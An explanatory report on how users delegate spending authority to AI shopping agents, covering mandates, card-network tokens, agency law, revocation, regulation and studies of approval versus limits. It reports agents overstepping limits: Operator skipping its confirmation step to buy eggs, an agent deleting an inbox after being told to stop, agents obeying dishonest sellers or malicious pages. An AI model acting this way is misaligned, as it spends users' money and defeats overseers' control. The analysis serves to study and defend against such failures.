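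AP2's documentation presents signed intent as its answer to agents that "hallucinate" (invent or misread facts). According to its security notes, however, an attacker may still steer the agent towards a bad product, and the constraints only cap the loss. For the household, the cap is $80 per purchase and $300 per month.

Circumstances can change after the user signs. Blackburn and colleagues warn that software can produce a valid signature outside the purpose it was given, or after the authority behind it has changed. ChainIT has a commercial interest in the problem because it sells a system that checks authority just before payment, but the problem is real. A human assistant should stop ordering dishwasher tablets once the user no longer has a dishwasher, but a signed mandate that lists the tablets still permits their purchase until it expires. AP2 recommends that the agent platform let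 users manage their active mandates and notify them of purchases, but this helps only if users check.

A mandate protects a shop much as a written power of attorney protects whoever relies on it. UCP's specification describes the checkout mandate as a proof that protects the business. In purchase C, for example, the records under the limits-only mandate show that the user allowed a purchase of up to $80 at that shop, which makes it harder for the user to argue that the agent had no authority to buy the ink.

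### What the card networks add

AP2 limits what an agent can do without requiring anyone to trust the agent, and it lets shops decide which agents to deal with. The card networks focus more on identifying the agent that is paying. Under Agent Pay, which Mastercard introduced in April 2025, agents register with the network before they pay, and each uses a payment token tied to that agent. Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol, published in October 2025, has agents sign their requests to a shop, which can check the signature against a key in Visa's directory. This answers part of Amazon's complaint about agents that shops can't tell apart from customers.

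The issuer can cancel a token that belongs to one agent without replacing the card, so a user who no longer trusts the agent can cut it off and keep using the card for everything else. The token would also make it clearer to the bank whose permission the user is withdrawing, which is uncertain under Regulation E when the agent is a program.

Spending controls, such as those Visa and OpenAI plan, are less settled. Mastercard is also working on agents that buy for businesses. Fortune describes a coffee shop that authorises an agent to buy services from web and advertising companies for a launch campaign. The shop specifies the purpose and the type of supplier, and the agent chooses the rest. A network can check whether the payee is an advertising company, but not whether the advertisement was worth buying.

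The networks could also decide who pays when an agent makes a mistake. When chip cards arrived, the networks made whichever party had not adopted the technology bear certain losses from counterfeit cards. This "liability shift" gave shops a strong reason to buy new terminals. A similar rule could move the loss away from a shop that had properly checked a mandate, although no network rule can take away the refund rights that federal law gives consumers.

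Wagman wrote in November 2026 that there was no rule yet for who bears the loss when an agent spends within its authority but not as the user wanted. AP2 doesn't set one either. Its stated aim is to supply evidence that helps the networks develop principles of liability. A shop that checks every signature therefore has better evidence in a dispute but no guarantee of winning. Wagman doubts that the companies now writing the protocols will settle the question, because each would prefer that someone else bear the loss.

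### ChatGPT Wallet

OpenAI avoided most of these difficulties by keeping the user present. ChatGPT Wallet, launched on 13 November 2026, requires a security check for every purchase, according to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026). OpenAI built it with American Express, Mastercard and Visa, and offers it first to ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States through dots, its personal agent service. The Paypers reports that it is the first use of American Express's Agentic Commerce Experiences programme.

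The user adds a card once. When the agent is ready to pay, the user sees the shop, items, total and chosen card, and approves with a face or fingerprint scan. The network then issues a payment token in place of the real card details. Each approval creates a record of what the user allowed the agent to buy.

This is close to AP2's path with the user present, but a shop can accept the token through its existing checkout without signing a cart or checking a mandate. Some websites still block automated visitors, and fraud systems may decline legitimate purchases. OpenAI is working with payment and fraud prevention companies to reduce such refusals, and it advises shops to set their firewalls to recognise agents that sign their requests.

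An approved payment doesn't guarantee that the shop has accepted the order. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Wallet, allowing AI agents to shop and pay* reports that OpenAI advises users to check the shop's own confirmation. Shops remain responsible for delivery and returns, and cardholders keep their protections for eligible disputes, such as claims over defective goods. Those protections do little for a user who mistakenly approved the wrong item, if it arrives without defects.

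ChatGPT Wallet gives that user a better chance of noticing the printer ink before paying for it because, unlike a typical European payment approval, it shows the items. The user would also have to approve every detergent purchase.

OpenAI plans to let users approve purchases in advance by setting spending limits, product categories and time periods, with extra safeguards based on biometric checks and records of what they authorised. A category such as "household supplies" would be closer to the user's instruction than AP2's list of product numbers, but somebody would have to decide whether it includes items such as printer ink, which many shops sell in the same aisle as batteries and light bulbs.

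## How is an agent's act traced to someone who answers for it?

When a user approves a purchase of printer ink in ChatGPT Wallet, the approval records who decided to buy it and when. If an agent buys the same ink under standing authority, no such record exists, because no person decided on that purchase. The user set a monthly limit, the agent platform supplied the program, and the program selected the ink. To find out who answers for the purchase, an investigator has to combine the grant, which shows what the user allowed, with the log, which shows what the agent did.

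An act is harder to trace to someone responsible when one agent passes work to another. A shopping agent might use a second program to compare prices and a third to place the order, and each could belong to a different company. According to the law firm Wiggin, the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum, through which four British regulators coordinate, warns that such interactions and "cascading errors" may make it harder to establish responsibility.

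### May an agent appoint another agent?

By default, the common law doesn't let an agent delegate their authority. Lawyers still cite the Latin maxim *delegatus non potest delegare*, roughly "a delegate cannot delegate". TheNigeriaLawyer, a legal news site, quotes the English Court of Appeal's explanation in *De Bussche v Alt* (1878) that the maxim generally prevents an agent from making a third person the principal's agent. Most countries have a similar default because agency rests on personal confidence, according to *Ch.2 Formation and authority of agents, s.2*, a commentary on international contract rules. For example, someone who hires an assistant for their good judgement hasn't agreed to rely on another person's judgement.

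A principal can permit an agent to appoint someone else to do the work, and a court can infer permission from the nature of the business or the custom of the trade. In *De Bussche*, a shipowner's agents in China had the owner's consent to employ Alt, who was in Japan, to sell the ship for at least $90,000. Alt bought it himself at that price and resold it for $160,000. Because the owner had agreed to his appointment, Alt owed the owner an agent's loyalty and had to hand over the profit.

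Under a similar rule in Section 3.15 of the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent may appoint a sub-agent only with actual or apparent authority to do so, and is then responsible to the principal for what the sub-agent does. The sub-agent also becomes the principal's agent. If the household's assistant has permission to send a friend shopping and the friend buys the $140 blender without asking, the user can hold the assistant responsible.

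UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental institute that drafts model rules for private law, has a more permissive default. Its *Authority of Agents* lets an agent appoint a sub-agent for tasks that nobody would reasonably expect the agent to do personally. For example, if a Chinese museum asks a London dealer to buy a particular piece of Greek pottery at a German auction, the dealer may send a German sub-agent to buy it. If the museum leaves the choice of piece to the dealer's expertise, the dealer must do the buying personally but can still use a sub-agent to ship it. The sub-agent's purchase binds the museum only if it falls within both the dealer's authority and the authority the dealer passed on to the sub-agent.

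The museum example suggests a sensible line for shopping agents. A user would expect an agent to use other programs to place an order, but may not expect it to let a company the user has never heard of choose the goods.

The Restatement defines a sub-agent as a person, so one program does not legally appoint another as its sub-agent. If both programs belong to the same platform, the platform is using two tools. If the platform is the user's agent and gives work to another company, that company may be a sub-agent, and the platform would then be responsible for it. It is often unclear whether the platform is an agent, as the disagreement over agency law and software showed.

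### Narrower permissions at each step

Software can apply UNIDROIT's rule automatically by letting each agent pass on only part of the authority it received, which engineers call attenuation. In *Overlaying Governance*, Ibrahim and Li (2026) of Huawei explain that OAuth, a common standard for letting one app act in another on a user's behalf, does this poorly. The permissions listed in an OAuth token are fixed once it exists, and a chain of agents needs several nested tokens. Ibrahim and Li instead store each delegation as a link in a graph. Whenever an agent tries to act, the system checks its identity, the links that lead to it and any conditions, such as an expiry time.

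Suppose the household's agent uses two further agents to buy detergent in December.

| Agent | Authority comes from | Limit per purchase | Total limit | Expires |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Household agent | User | $80 | $300 | 31 December |
| Cleaning agent | Household agent | $70 | $150 | 31 December |
| Checkout agent | Cleaning agent | $65 | $65, for one purchase | After one hour |

The checkout agent can buy the $60 detergent. If a malicious web page tells it to buy the $75 ink instead, the payment fails, and the next day it can't buy anything. If the cleaning agent mistakenly gives it a limit of $90, the system should still refuse anything above $70, because no agent can pass on a higher limit than its own. The household agent can still buy the ink itself, since $75 is below its limit.

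Narrower permissions don't keep spending within the monthly limit either. Suppose the household agent also gives a pantry agent and a pharmacy agent $150 each. Each of the three grants is half of the household agent's $300 limit, but together they total $450. By 20 December the household has spent $180, leaving $120. The cleaning agent and the pantry agent then try to pay $60 and $70 at the same moment. If the system checks the balance for both payments before recording either, both succeed and the household has spent $310.

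The protocol that Blackburn and colleagues propose for ChainIT avoids this by reserving the money before it issues the single-use credential that lets a payment through. The detergent order reserves $60, so only $60 is left for the pantry agent, which has to wait or ask the user. If the shop rejects the detergent order, the system can release the money. In a chain of agents, each payment has to reserve money at every level, so the $60 counts against the checkout agent's $65, the cleaning agent's $150 and the household's $300. If the payment network doesn't reply, it is safest to keep the money reserved until somebody knows whether the payment went through.

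A simpler method is to give each of the three agents $100. Together they can't spend more than $300, and nobody has to keep a shared total. But if the pharmacy agent needs only $20, the pantry agent can't use the other $80. A shared limit is more flexible, but one party must see every payment. If the agents use cards from two banks, neither bank sees them all, so the agent platform probably has to keep the total.

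### Purchases in progress when the user revokes

After a user revokes an agent's authority, some purchases may still go ahead, depending on how far each one has progressed.

| Stage at noon | Does the purchase go ahead? | What the user can do |
|---|---|---|
| The agent is still comparing products | No, if the platform stops the agent | Nothing more |
| A sub-agent has permission that expires at 1 p.m. | Possibly, if nobody checks whether the permission is still valid | Warn the shop and the card issuer |
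| The shop has accepted the order but not charged the card | Usually yes, because the user was already bound | Cancel, if the shop's terms or consumer law allow it |
| The issuer has approved the payment | Usually yes | Ask the shop for a return or refund |

The sub-agent is the main technical problem. A shop that checks only the signature and expiry date on a permission will accept it until 1 p.m., even if the user has revoked it. ChainIT addresses this by checking the permission's status before payment. The system may rely on a recently saved status for a low-risk payment, but a high-risk payment requires a live check. This saves time on low-risk payments but lets a few through after the user has revoked permission.

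The user should therefore tell the platform, the card issuer and any shop that has dealt with the agent before, and the platform should stop the sub-agents. An "off" switch in the platform's app may notify only the platform, and a shop that hasn't been told may still hold the user to the agent's order, as it might if the user had dismissed a human assistant without telling it. UNIDROIT applies a similar rule when the principal reduces the agent's authority without ending it, so a user who lowers the limit from $80 to $50 should also tell the shops that knew the old limit.

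Stopping an agent completely isn't always best. Under UNIDROIT's rules, an agent may still do what is necessary to prevent harm to the principal after the authority ends. An agent who has bought perishable goods and then learns of the principal's death may store or resell them. A shopping agent may similarly need to cancel a hotel booking before the free cancellation period ends. A platform that cuts off all of the agent's access at once also removes the agent's ability to cancel, so it should either leave the agent that power or give the user a list of open orders.

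### What the log needs to contain

The law firm Lewis Silkin advises retailers to record what an agent did, what permissions it had and which organisation was responsible for each step (*Digital Regulators Looking At Agentic Commerce*, 2026). A log that omits the organisation can describe a mistake in full without showing whom the customer should complain to.

Permissions also change. If the user lowers the limit to $50 on 10 December, an arbiter reviewing a purchase from 5 December needs the limit that applied on that day. ChainIT's design records the version of the rules that produced each decision, along with any manual override. Nobody can edit a finished record, so returns and disputes go into a supplementary record linked to the original.

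For the ink purchase, a payment log would show $75, the name of the shop, the time and an $80 limit. It wouldn't show where the agent found the printer's model number, which an arbiter would need to know. Keeping everything the agent read would help, but it would also mean storing other people's emails. Even if nobody can edit the log, its entries may have been wrong when they were recorded.

Companies that add these records late have trouble filling the gaps. According to National Law Review's *AI in UK Financial Services*, the FCA found that some British financial firms had deployed AI tools before deciding who was accountable for them. When problems appeared, staff had no clear way to escalate them. Other firms had no formal process for testing and approving uses of AI, which left gaps in their documentation.

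### Responsibility inside a regulated firm

The FCA's *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026), published in November, sets out what the British financial regulator expects of firms, technology providers and social media platforms. Regulated firms and their senior managers remain responsible for compliance, even if another company supplies the AI system, The Paypers reports.

The managers don't have to approve each of the agent's acts. They must take "reasonable steps" to understand the risks, oversee the system effectively and make sure staff can escalate problems, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Address AI Agent Risks or Face Action, FCA Warns Financial Firms*. This duty suits standing authority, because the FCA can judge how managers set up and supervised the agent even when nobody decided on the act that went wrong. If a firm breaks the rules, the FCA can impose fines, ban individuals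 from regulated work, censure the firm publicly or prosecute.

A system that somebody else built is hard to understand. A survey by the Bank of England and the FCA, summarised in Legal 500's *AI In Financial Services* (2026), found that 81 per cent relied on vendors' assurances and contracts for their most important outside systems. Of the 105 firms that completed the full survey, 80 per cent had deployed agents, but mostly to support decisions that people made and carried out. Only 2 per cent reported agents with broad autonomy, so few managers have yet had to explain a decision that nobody on their staff made.

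The guidance also covers customers who send their own agents to a bank. The FCA wants firms to work out how they will know they are dealing with an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do and how the customer can get help. Firms should consider whether to accept payments that an AI agent instructs or that come from a digital wallet it controls, and what liabilities this could create. The FCA does not give one answer for every firm, so British banks may reach different conclusions, as American banks did after Meta released Muse.

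Agent platforms can't avoid regulation by calling themselves technology providers. If an agent provides payment services, arranges credit or gives financial advice, its provider may need FCA authorisation. The FCA also plans to work with industry and AI companies on a framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to Legal 500's summary. The FCA's rules on reporting major incidents will extend to significant AI failures and near misses.

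Outside finance, the main British text is *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy*, a joint statement that the DRCF's competition, financial, data protection and communications regulators published on 30 October 2026. According to Lewis Silkin, it makes clear that an agent's autonomy "does not diminish the responsibility" of organisations that deploy it. The regulators want businesses to consider how users authorise an agent's actions, how to disclose commercial interests behind its recommendations, who is accountable and how users can get redress. The statement makes it harder for a company to blame its own software, but a user whose purchase passed through three companies' agents still has to find out which of them made the mistake.

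The regulators also wrote a joint letter to ministers on 16 November, shortly before Meta launched Muse in Britain. Legal 500's *Meta's Muse And The Regulation Of AI Agents In The UK* (2026) reports that Meta amended its consumer terms after discussions with the competition regulator and agreed to a monitoring arrangement with the data protection regulator as the product develops. This matters for standing authority because an update can change what an agent does while the user's grant stays the same. A retailer might let an outside agent check order status and later find that it can also request refunds. The retailer's contract with the agent's supplier should settle who approves such a change.

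### What engineers have tested and what they have only designed

The most advanced test in real use also gives the agent the least choice. GoCardless, a British payment company, took part in the FCA's AI Live Testing programme and went live in September 2026 with the food bank charity Trussell. According to its *Five lessons from testing agentic payments with the FCA* (2026), a donor can ask an AI agent about the charity and set up a recurring donation in the same chat. The donor confirms the payment in a GoCardless checkout and can cancel the Direct Debit at any time. Because the donor has personally approved the payee and the arrangement, a complaint about a payment is no harder to trace than for any other Direct Debit. GoCardless concludes that bank payments suit agents better than cards, but it has a commercial interest in that conclusion, and the agent in the test did not choose among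 goods or shops.

Ibrahim and Li have published working code, proofs that agents receive only the access their delegations allow, and speed tests on large artificial sets of permissions. This is good evidence that software can check a chain of delegations each time an agent acts. Their examples concern access to documents and mailboxes. A shopping agent would also need a running total of its spending, which a permission check alone doesn't provide.

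Blackburn and colleagues address that total directly, but their paper describes an architecture and an illustrative scenario rather than a trial. One of its best ideas is to let the AI agent propose a payment without ever holding the account credentials. Ordinary software decides whether to release the money, and a person must approve the exact transaction if the payee is new or the amount is higher. This protects the user only if every payment goes through that software, because an agent that also knows the user's card number can use the card instead.

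The most ambitious proposal, in *Law at the Speed of AI* (Blycha, Myint and colleagues, 2026), is a registry that ties every agent to an identified person or company. Each agent would also carry legal terms that software evaluates whenever the agent acts, and the responsible person could end its authority. Blycha and colleagues argue that current technical standards can show that a system allowed an agent to act, but not who is legally responsible for the agent or whether its authority was valid. The proposal is still a design, and they list the detailed specification, the analysis of possible attacks and empirical testing among the open questions.

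They may overstate how much of the problem is legal. American law already tends to attribute a program's order to the person using the program, and British regulators hold companies responsible for the agents they deploy. Finding that person or company is often harder in practice, and a registry would help. Visa and Mastercard already do part of this by registering agents that pay through their networks.

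A general registry would work only if shops and banks refused unregistered agents, as Blycha and colleagues recommend. A program run on a home computer might then be unable to buy detergent, even with its owner's full permission. Whoever ran the registry would also gain some of the power to decide which agents may shop, a power Amazon has been seeking in court.

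## Is approving each purchase safer than setting limits in advance?

A good log helps settle who is responsible for a purchase after the money is spent, but approval can stop the purchase first. Suppose the agent tries to buy ink cartridges for a printer the household's user doesn't own, which the $80 limit would allow. If the user sees "ink cartridges, $75, no returns" on their phone, they can refuse and lose nothing, and nobody has to argue about what the agent reasonably believed.

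One argument for limits is that people stop reading requests when a program keeps asking them the same question. Anthropic calls this "approval fatigue" in *How we built Claude Code auto mode*. A $300 cap on a card works as well on the thousandth purchase as on the first, and it works while the user is asleep. Jack Forestell, Visa's product chief, also expects users to tire of approving purchases. In an interview with Ortutay and Sweet (2026), in *Visa thinks it's a great idea for AI agents to shop*, he imagined a user who has approved a thousand purchases and whose agent then offers to "just not check".

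Which form of consent is safer depends largely on how often agents make bad requests and how many of those requests people catch. Researchers have begun to measure both.

### Do people read what they approve?

Most of the data come from programming, where AI agents ask for permission before they run commands on a computer. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (August 2026) reported that users of its programming agent approve 97% of these prompts. It also reported that 62% of users had at some point bypassed the checks or told the agent not to ask again about certain commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts switched off.

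The 97% approval rate alone doesn't show whether people review requests carefully. If one in twenty of an agent's requests is bad, a perfect approver still approves 95% of them. A better measure is how people respond to the bad requests, which Anthropic tested with 1,053 paid professional testers. Partway through a coding session, the experimenters replaced the text of one approval prompt with a clearly dangerous command, which never ran. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

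The testers had nothing at stake, so they may have been less careful than people spending their own money. Anthropic also had a reason to stress the weakness of human review, because it published these figures to explain why it was replacing most prompts with an automated check. But the decline over a session fits what users say elsewhere. The software practitioners interviewed for *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) said they became less careful over time, clicked through familiar prompts and sometimes skipped review when short of time. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examines 290 reports of problems with agents and finds that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 reports the user had let actions go through automatically, and in 31 the prompt did not show what the action would do.

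A better approval prompt helps users judge requests. In *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026) asked 80 volunteers to make 12 approval decisions each, half of them about requests that broke the user's instructions. In one scenario, the user has told an agent to send an auditor only summary totals, but the agent builds a file from the raw invoices and asks to send it. The recipient and file name both look fine, so only someone who knows what went into the file can see the problem.

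Volunteers who saw an ordinary prompt approved 55.0% of the bad requests. Those who also saw the exact details, the user's original instruction and a full history approved 32.5%. When the prompt instead stated the combined effect in one sentence and linked it to the evidence, volunteers approved 24.2%. Extra information clearly reduced bad approvals, but the difference between the last two versions could be due to chance. Compared with the ordinary prompt, the most helpful one raised the median decision time from 16 to 33 seconds and lowered approval of legitimate requests from 92% to 86%.

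A European payment approval that shows €75 and a shop's name is close to the ordinary prompt. The kind of prompt Hossain and colleagues recommend would show that the shop won't take the ink back and that the agent has no record of a printer. Their volunteers may still have been more alert than a household would be, because half the requests they saw were bad.

People who check an agent's work may not realise what they are missing. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), 36 participants oversaw AI agents' work on code, running tests and inspecting the results. Their confidence was about the same on every task, although the share of defects they found varied widely.

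### Standing rules that still ask

The experiment closest to the household example is in Yan (2026), *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* Yan had 113 Americans from outside the software industry supervise a simulated assistant through a day of 18 actions. Eleven, such as booking a ride to the airport, were needed to do what the user had asked. The other seven went beyond the request and included buying a $25 airport lounge pass and adding $12 of travel insurance.

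One group approved or refused every action. For a second group, an AI model let some actions through and referred the rest to the participant. The third group set standing rules beforehand, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

| Group | People | Average prompts per person | Unrequested actions blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
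| Approves every action | 34 | 18.0 | 60% |
| Model refers some actions | 44 | 10.0 | 54% |
| Sets standing rules | 35 | 10.9 | 40% |

The standing rules protected people worst, mainly because participants decided so little in advance. They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, including 31 of the 35 about money. When the assistant then asked, they approved 67% of the unrequested actions they saw, compared with 40% in the group that decided on each action individually. For the lounge pass, the figures were 61% and 32%. Yan can't explain the difference, partly because the rules group saw only the actions that its own rules required the assistant to ask about.

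These results are stronger evidence against "ask me" as a safeguard than against limits. Participants couldn't set a dollar limit. They could forbid all spending, but that would also have blocked the ride. A $20 cap would have stopped the lounge pass, allowed the insurance and perhaps stopped the ride. The study used a scripted day without real money. Yan assigned the last participants only to the rules group, but the result was similar without them.

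### What people say they would use

Yan's participants preferred to be asked, and so do many British consumers. The research company Yonder surveyed 5,026 UK adults with bank accounts in April 2026 for the FCA's *AI Consumer Research*, part of the Mills review. Each person read descriptions of three versions of one financial service, such as managing insurance or moving money between accounts, and said whether they would use each one.

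| What the AI does | All respondents who would use it | Respondents who had used AI |
|---|---|---|
| Reviews the accounts and makes recommendations | 36% | 48% |
| Takes action, but asks permission each time | 30% | 40% |
| Acts alone on instructions or goals set in advance | 20% | 28% |

Shoppers also seem to want to keep the final decision. *Preference Is Not Permission* (Shimizu, HtaungKham and Fan, 2026) cites a survey of 25,590 people in which 74% would delegate routine shopping tasks but only about one in ten would let an agent complete the purchase alone.

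Both surveys measure willingness, which is a poor guide to safety. Yan's participants reported a high sense of control in all three groups, including the one that let most unrequested actions through. Some of the willingness may rest on a mistake about the law. Only 40% of the FCA's respondents knew they would have no formal route to redress if they took investment advice from a general-purpose AI tool and it went wrong. People also have reasons to be reluctant, and 68% were highly concerned about misuse of their data, which an approval button does not prevent.

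### How often do shopping agents go wrong?

The answer depends heavily on the model. *Agent Money Benchmark* (Chen, Hsieh and Fu, 2026) tested 12 current models on 80 payment tasks, with one attempt per task, small budgets and simulated sellers, some of them dishonest. The models failed 175 of the 960 attempts, or 18%, and 119 of the failures included a payment or budget error. But Gemini 4 Argon, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Fable 5.2 each passed 79 of the 80 tasks and made no such errors. GPT-6 Luna passed two of the 26 tasks designed around dishonest sellers. Chen and colleagues work for BlockRun, which runs the gateway they used to reach the models.

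When a seller asked for a second payment for something the agent had already bought, the agent paid again in 52 of 108 cases. Claude Opus 5.5 refused all nine requests it received, while Claude Sonnet 5.5, from the same company, paid all nine. A household's exposure to this trick therefore depends on which model the agent platform uses.

Neither approval nor a cap is well suited to catching a repeated charge, which is usually small and comes from a familiar seller. Ordinary software can compare each charge with earlier receipts and with the seller's listed price. Chen and colleagues recommend both checks before payment. Repeat charges and above-list prices made up 112 of the 141 successful tricks they recorded.

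Agents also make ordinary shopping mistakes. In *PAUSE* (2026), a test of personal assistants, the strongest models shopped well overall but did noticeably worse on quantities and sizes, vouchers and account balances. *ComboShoppingBench* (2026) tests agents on assembling several products within a budget, using coupons, and concludes that they are still far from reliable. A monthly budget would stop an order for forty bottles of detergent, but not an order for two when the user wanted one.

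Sellers can influence an agent without breaking any rule. *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (Allouah, Besbes and colleagues, 2025) tested AI models on a mock shop page of eight products and found that all three models in its main experiments favoured the top row. One of them, GPT-4.1, missed a slightly cheaper but otherwise identical item about 9% of the time. When a seller's AI rewrote a product description, the product's share of sales rose significantly in a quarter of the experiments. An update to another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, changed its preference from the bottom row to the top.

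Buecheler, Berbeglia and Guo (2026), in *A Cue's Hidden Price*, measured this influence in money. They had seven models choose between two closely matched products, either headphones or coffee machines. They added a sentence such as a best-seller claim to one product and raised its price until the model chose it only half the time. Over 113,472 trials, claims that nearly always decided the choice at equal prices were worth from 1.6% to 21.4% of the price. At the top of that range, an agent would be as likely to pick $121 headphones with the claim as closely matched $100 ones without it.

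Many of the models in both studies are now old, and newer ones may resist better. But *Is Your LLM-as-a-Recommender Agent Trustable?* (2026), which tested Gemini 3 Pro among others, found that claims of large sales cut accuracy on shopping tasks by 18.5% to 24.5%. A user is unlikely to catch such an error when approving the purchase, because the product suits them, the price looks normal and the same claim may persuade them too. A spending limit doesn't catch it either, unless the markup pushes the price over the limit.

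### When the agent doesn't ask

Riedl and Desai discuss a case from February 2025, when Geoffrey Fowler, a Washington Post columnist, asked OpenAI's Operator, an early AI agent, to find cheap eggs for delivery. Operator bought a dozen for $31.43, skipping the confirmation step that OpenAI had designed it to take before completing a purchase. Yan describes a more alarming failure that did not involve money. A safety researcher told an agent to "confirm before acting", but it began deleting messages from her real inbox and continued after she told it to stop.

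In both cases, only the agent could ensure that the instruction was followed. ChatGPT Wallet's fingerprint check and a cap enforced by the card's issuer are stronger because the payment can't go ahead unless it meets them. A cap stated only in a chat with the agent is no better than a request to confirm. Even an agent that follows instructions may be a poor judge of when to ask. Shimizu and colleagues told 16 models that the user didn't want to hear from them unless necessary, and found that models went ahead even when they had themselves recorded that the evidence about the product was missing.

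### What the mistakes cost

Suppose a household's agent makes ten $30 purchases a month, and each has a 5% chance of being wrong and worthless. The agent would then make one mistake every two months on average, losing the household $15 a month. The 5% is an assumption. It lies between the failure rate of the best models in *Agent Money Benchmark*, just over 1%, and the average of 18%, but the benchmark's tasks included far more dishonest sellers than a household normally meets.

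Approval reduces the $15 by the share of mistakes the user catches. The table lists two hypothetical users alongside the rates researchers measured.

| Approver | Mistakes caught | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody | 0% | $15.00 |
| Anthropic's testers after 50 prompts | 5% | $14.25 |
| Inattentive user (invented) | 20% | $12.00 |
| Volunteers with an ordinary prompt, Hossain and colleagues | 45% | $8.25 |
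| Volunteers with the most helpful prompt, Hossain and colleagues | 76% | $3.63 |
| Careful user (invented) | 90% | $1.50 |

The measured rates come from decisions about commands, files and messages as well as purchases, so they are only a rough guide. Still, none of these groups came near 90%. Approvers also refuse good purchases. At the rate for the most helpful prompt, the user would turn down more than one correct order a month and might run out of detergent.

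The comparison changes if an attacker takes control of the agent. With only a cap, the attacker can spend the full $300 every month until the user notices, so a user who doesn't read statements for two months can lose $600. With approval, the attacker needs a "yes" for each purchase, and the first request the user refuses may alert them to the attack. Suppose the attacker attempts ten fraudulent $30 purchases. If the user has a 20% chance of catching each one, regardless of earlier approvals, and cuts the agent off after the first refusal, the average loss would be about $107. A user who approves everything by reflex would lose the whole $300. Approval helps most here because repeated requests give the user several chances to spot the attack, while an ordinary mistake gives them only one.

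Such attacks are probably rare. If the chance of one were 1% a month and the user noticed within the month, the risk would add only $3 to the expected loss under a cap. For most households, the cap matters more in the worst month than in the average one, because it limits the loss to an amount they have chosen.

### Asking about some purchases and not others

Users can approve some purchases individually and set limits in advance for others. India's UPI Circle offers payments without approval up to a low limit, and larger payments with approval. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) describes a common arrangement for AI agents, in which software blocks dangerous actions, allows low-risk ones and sends the rest to a person, depending on whether the action can be undone and how much damage a mistake would do. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) reserves confirmation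 for steps that are irreversible, ambiguous or outside the ordinary scope of the task.

Companies already let AI agents take some actions without a person approving each one. According to Anthropic's *Running auto mode in production*, an engineer at the self-driving technology company Nuro built a system in which a small AI model approved routine actions, about 90% of the total, and sent sensitive ones to a person. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent-Human Interaction Problem*, note that Anthropic cut requests for approval by 84% by letting its programming agent act freely inside a sandbox, a closed environment that limits the damage it can do. They add that this works only if somebody sets up the sandbox correctly. For a shopping agent, the equivalent is a separate payment card with a low spending limit.

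A price threshold, such as the household's $80, would not require approval for any of the ten $30 purchases. Whether the user can return the goods is a more useful test for these purchases. Suppose the shops take back eight of the ten items, returning a wrong one costs $5 in postage and trouble, and the other two are final sales.

| Arrangement | Prompts per month | Expected loss per month |
|---|---|---|
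| Limits only | 0 | $5.00 |
| Approve all ten, catching 20% of mistakes | 10 | $4.00 |
| Approve the two final sales, catching 20% | 2 | $4.40 |
| Approve the two final sales, catching 60% | 2 | $3.20 |
| Agent may buy only returnable goods, all ten of them | 0 | $2.50 |

Returns provide most of the protection. They cut the loss without any approval from $15 to $5, provided the user notices the wrong item and sends it back in time. Approving only the final sales gives 40 cents less protection than approving everything, but takes eight fewer prompts. If the shorter list makes the user more attentive, it protects them better than approving everything. A shorter list may not be enough to do that, since Anthropic's testers missed most of the dangerous commands even early in a session. But Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it shows them and only 3% of its requests to run a command, so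 people seem to look harder when asked about something they care about.

People differ on when an agent should ask before buying. Shimizu and colleagues gave 15 people shopping and hotel scenarios and asked them to decide, from a given customer's point of view, whether the agent should buy, ask first or not buy. The answers depended on whether the agent had enough information about the product, whether the customer could undo the purchase, how the price compared with the customer's usual limit and whether there was real urgency. "Ask first" was the most common answer, but people disagreed about particular cases. A simple program trained on 30 to 40 of a person's answers predicted their other answers with a median score of 0.79, better than any of the AI models. What it learned about clothes did not carry over to hotels.

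At ten purchases a month, a user would have to approve every purchase for three or four months to supply that many answers, and the answers would have to reflect what the user wanted. *Let the Agent Do It?* warns that repeated approval may reflect fatigue or time pressure rather than a preference. In Forestell's example, an agent treats a thousand quick approvals as permission to stop asking, but the user could have stopped reading after the first fifty. Which purchases the user kept and which they returned would be better evidence of their preferences.

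## Who bears the loss when an agent stays within its limits and buys the wrong thing?

In purchase C, the shop delivers the printer ink the agent ordered, on time and at the advertised price of $75. The agent didn't have to ask the user first because the price was below $80. But the ink doesn't fit any printer the user owns, and the shop won't take it back. Someone has to bear the $75 loss, less whatever the cartridges sell for online.

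Refund rights for unauthorised payments mostly don't help, because the user gave the agent authority to pay. The right to dispute goods also fits poorly, since the shop delivered what the agent ordered. An article on Mondaq, a site that publishes law firms' analyses, calls such purchases "misauthorized". The user delegated something, the agent was genuine and the shop relied on ordinary signals, but the purchase isn't what the user wanted.

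Goodwin gives the example of a connecting flight that meets all the user's conditions but leaves one hour to clear customs and recheck bags. Most people would agree that a usable ticket was an implied condition, but they might not agree that an instruction to "keep the household stocked" excludes printer ink.

### Why no general rule settles it

Payment law divides losses between the payer and the issuer, and sales law divides them between the buyer and the shop. Neither covers the agent platform if it didn't hold the money or sell the ink. Any loss between the user and the platform is then governed by their contract and the common law, which Goodwin expects courts to apply case by case. Katie Haun, a former federal prosecutor who now runs a venture capital firm, also thinks the courts will set the rules before Congress does, according to Newcomer's *Early Optimism Reigns on Agentic Commerce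 + Personal Agents*. But hardly anyone will sue over $75 of ink, so the platform's terms will decide most of these disputes.

Under OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), users are responsible for the transactions the company's personal agents make for them. They must give the agent "appropriate purchase guidance", monitor their accounts and promptly raise errors with their bank or payment provider. The bank can see the amount and the shop but usually doesn't know what the user asked for, so it often can't judge whether the agent bought the wrong thing.

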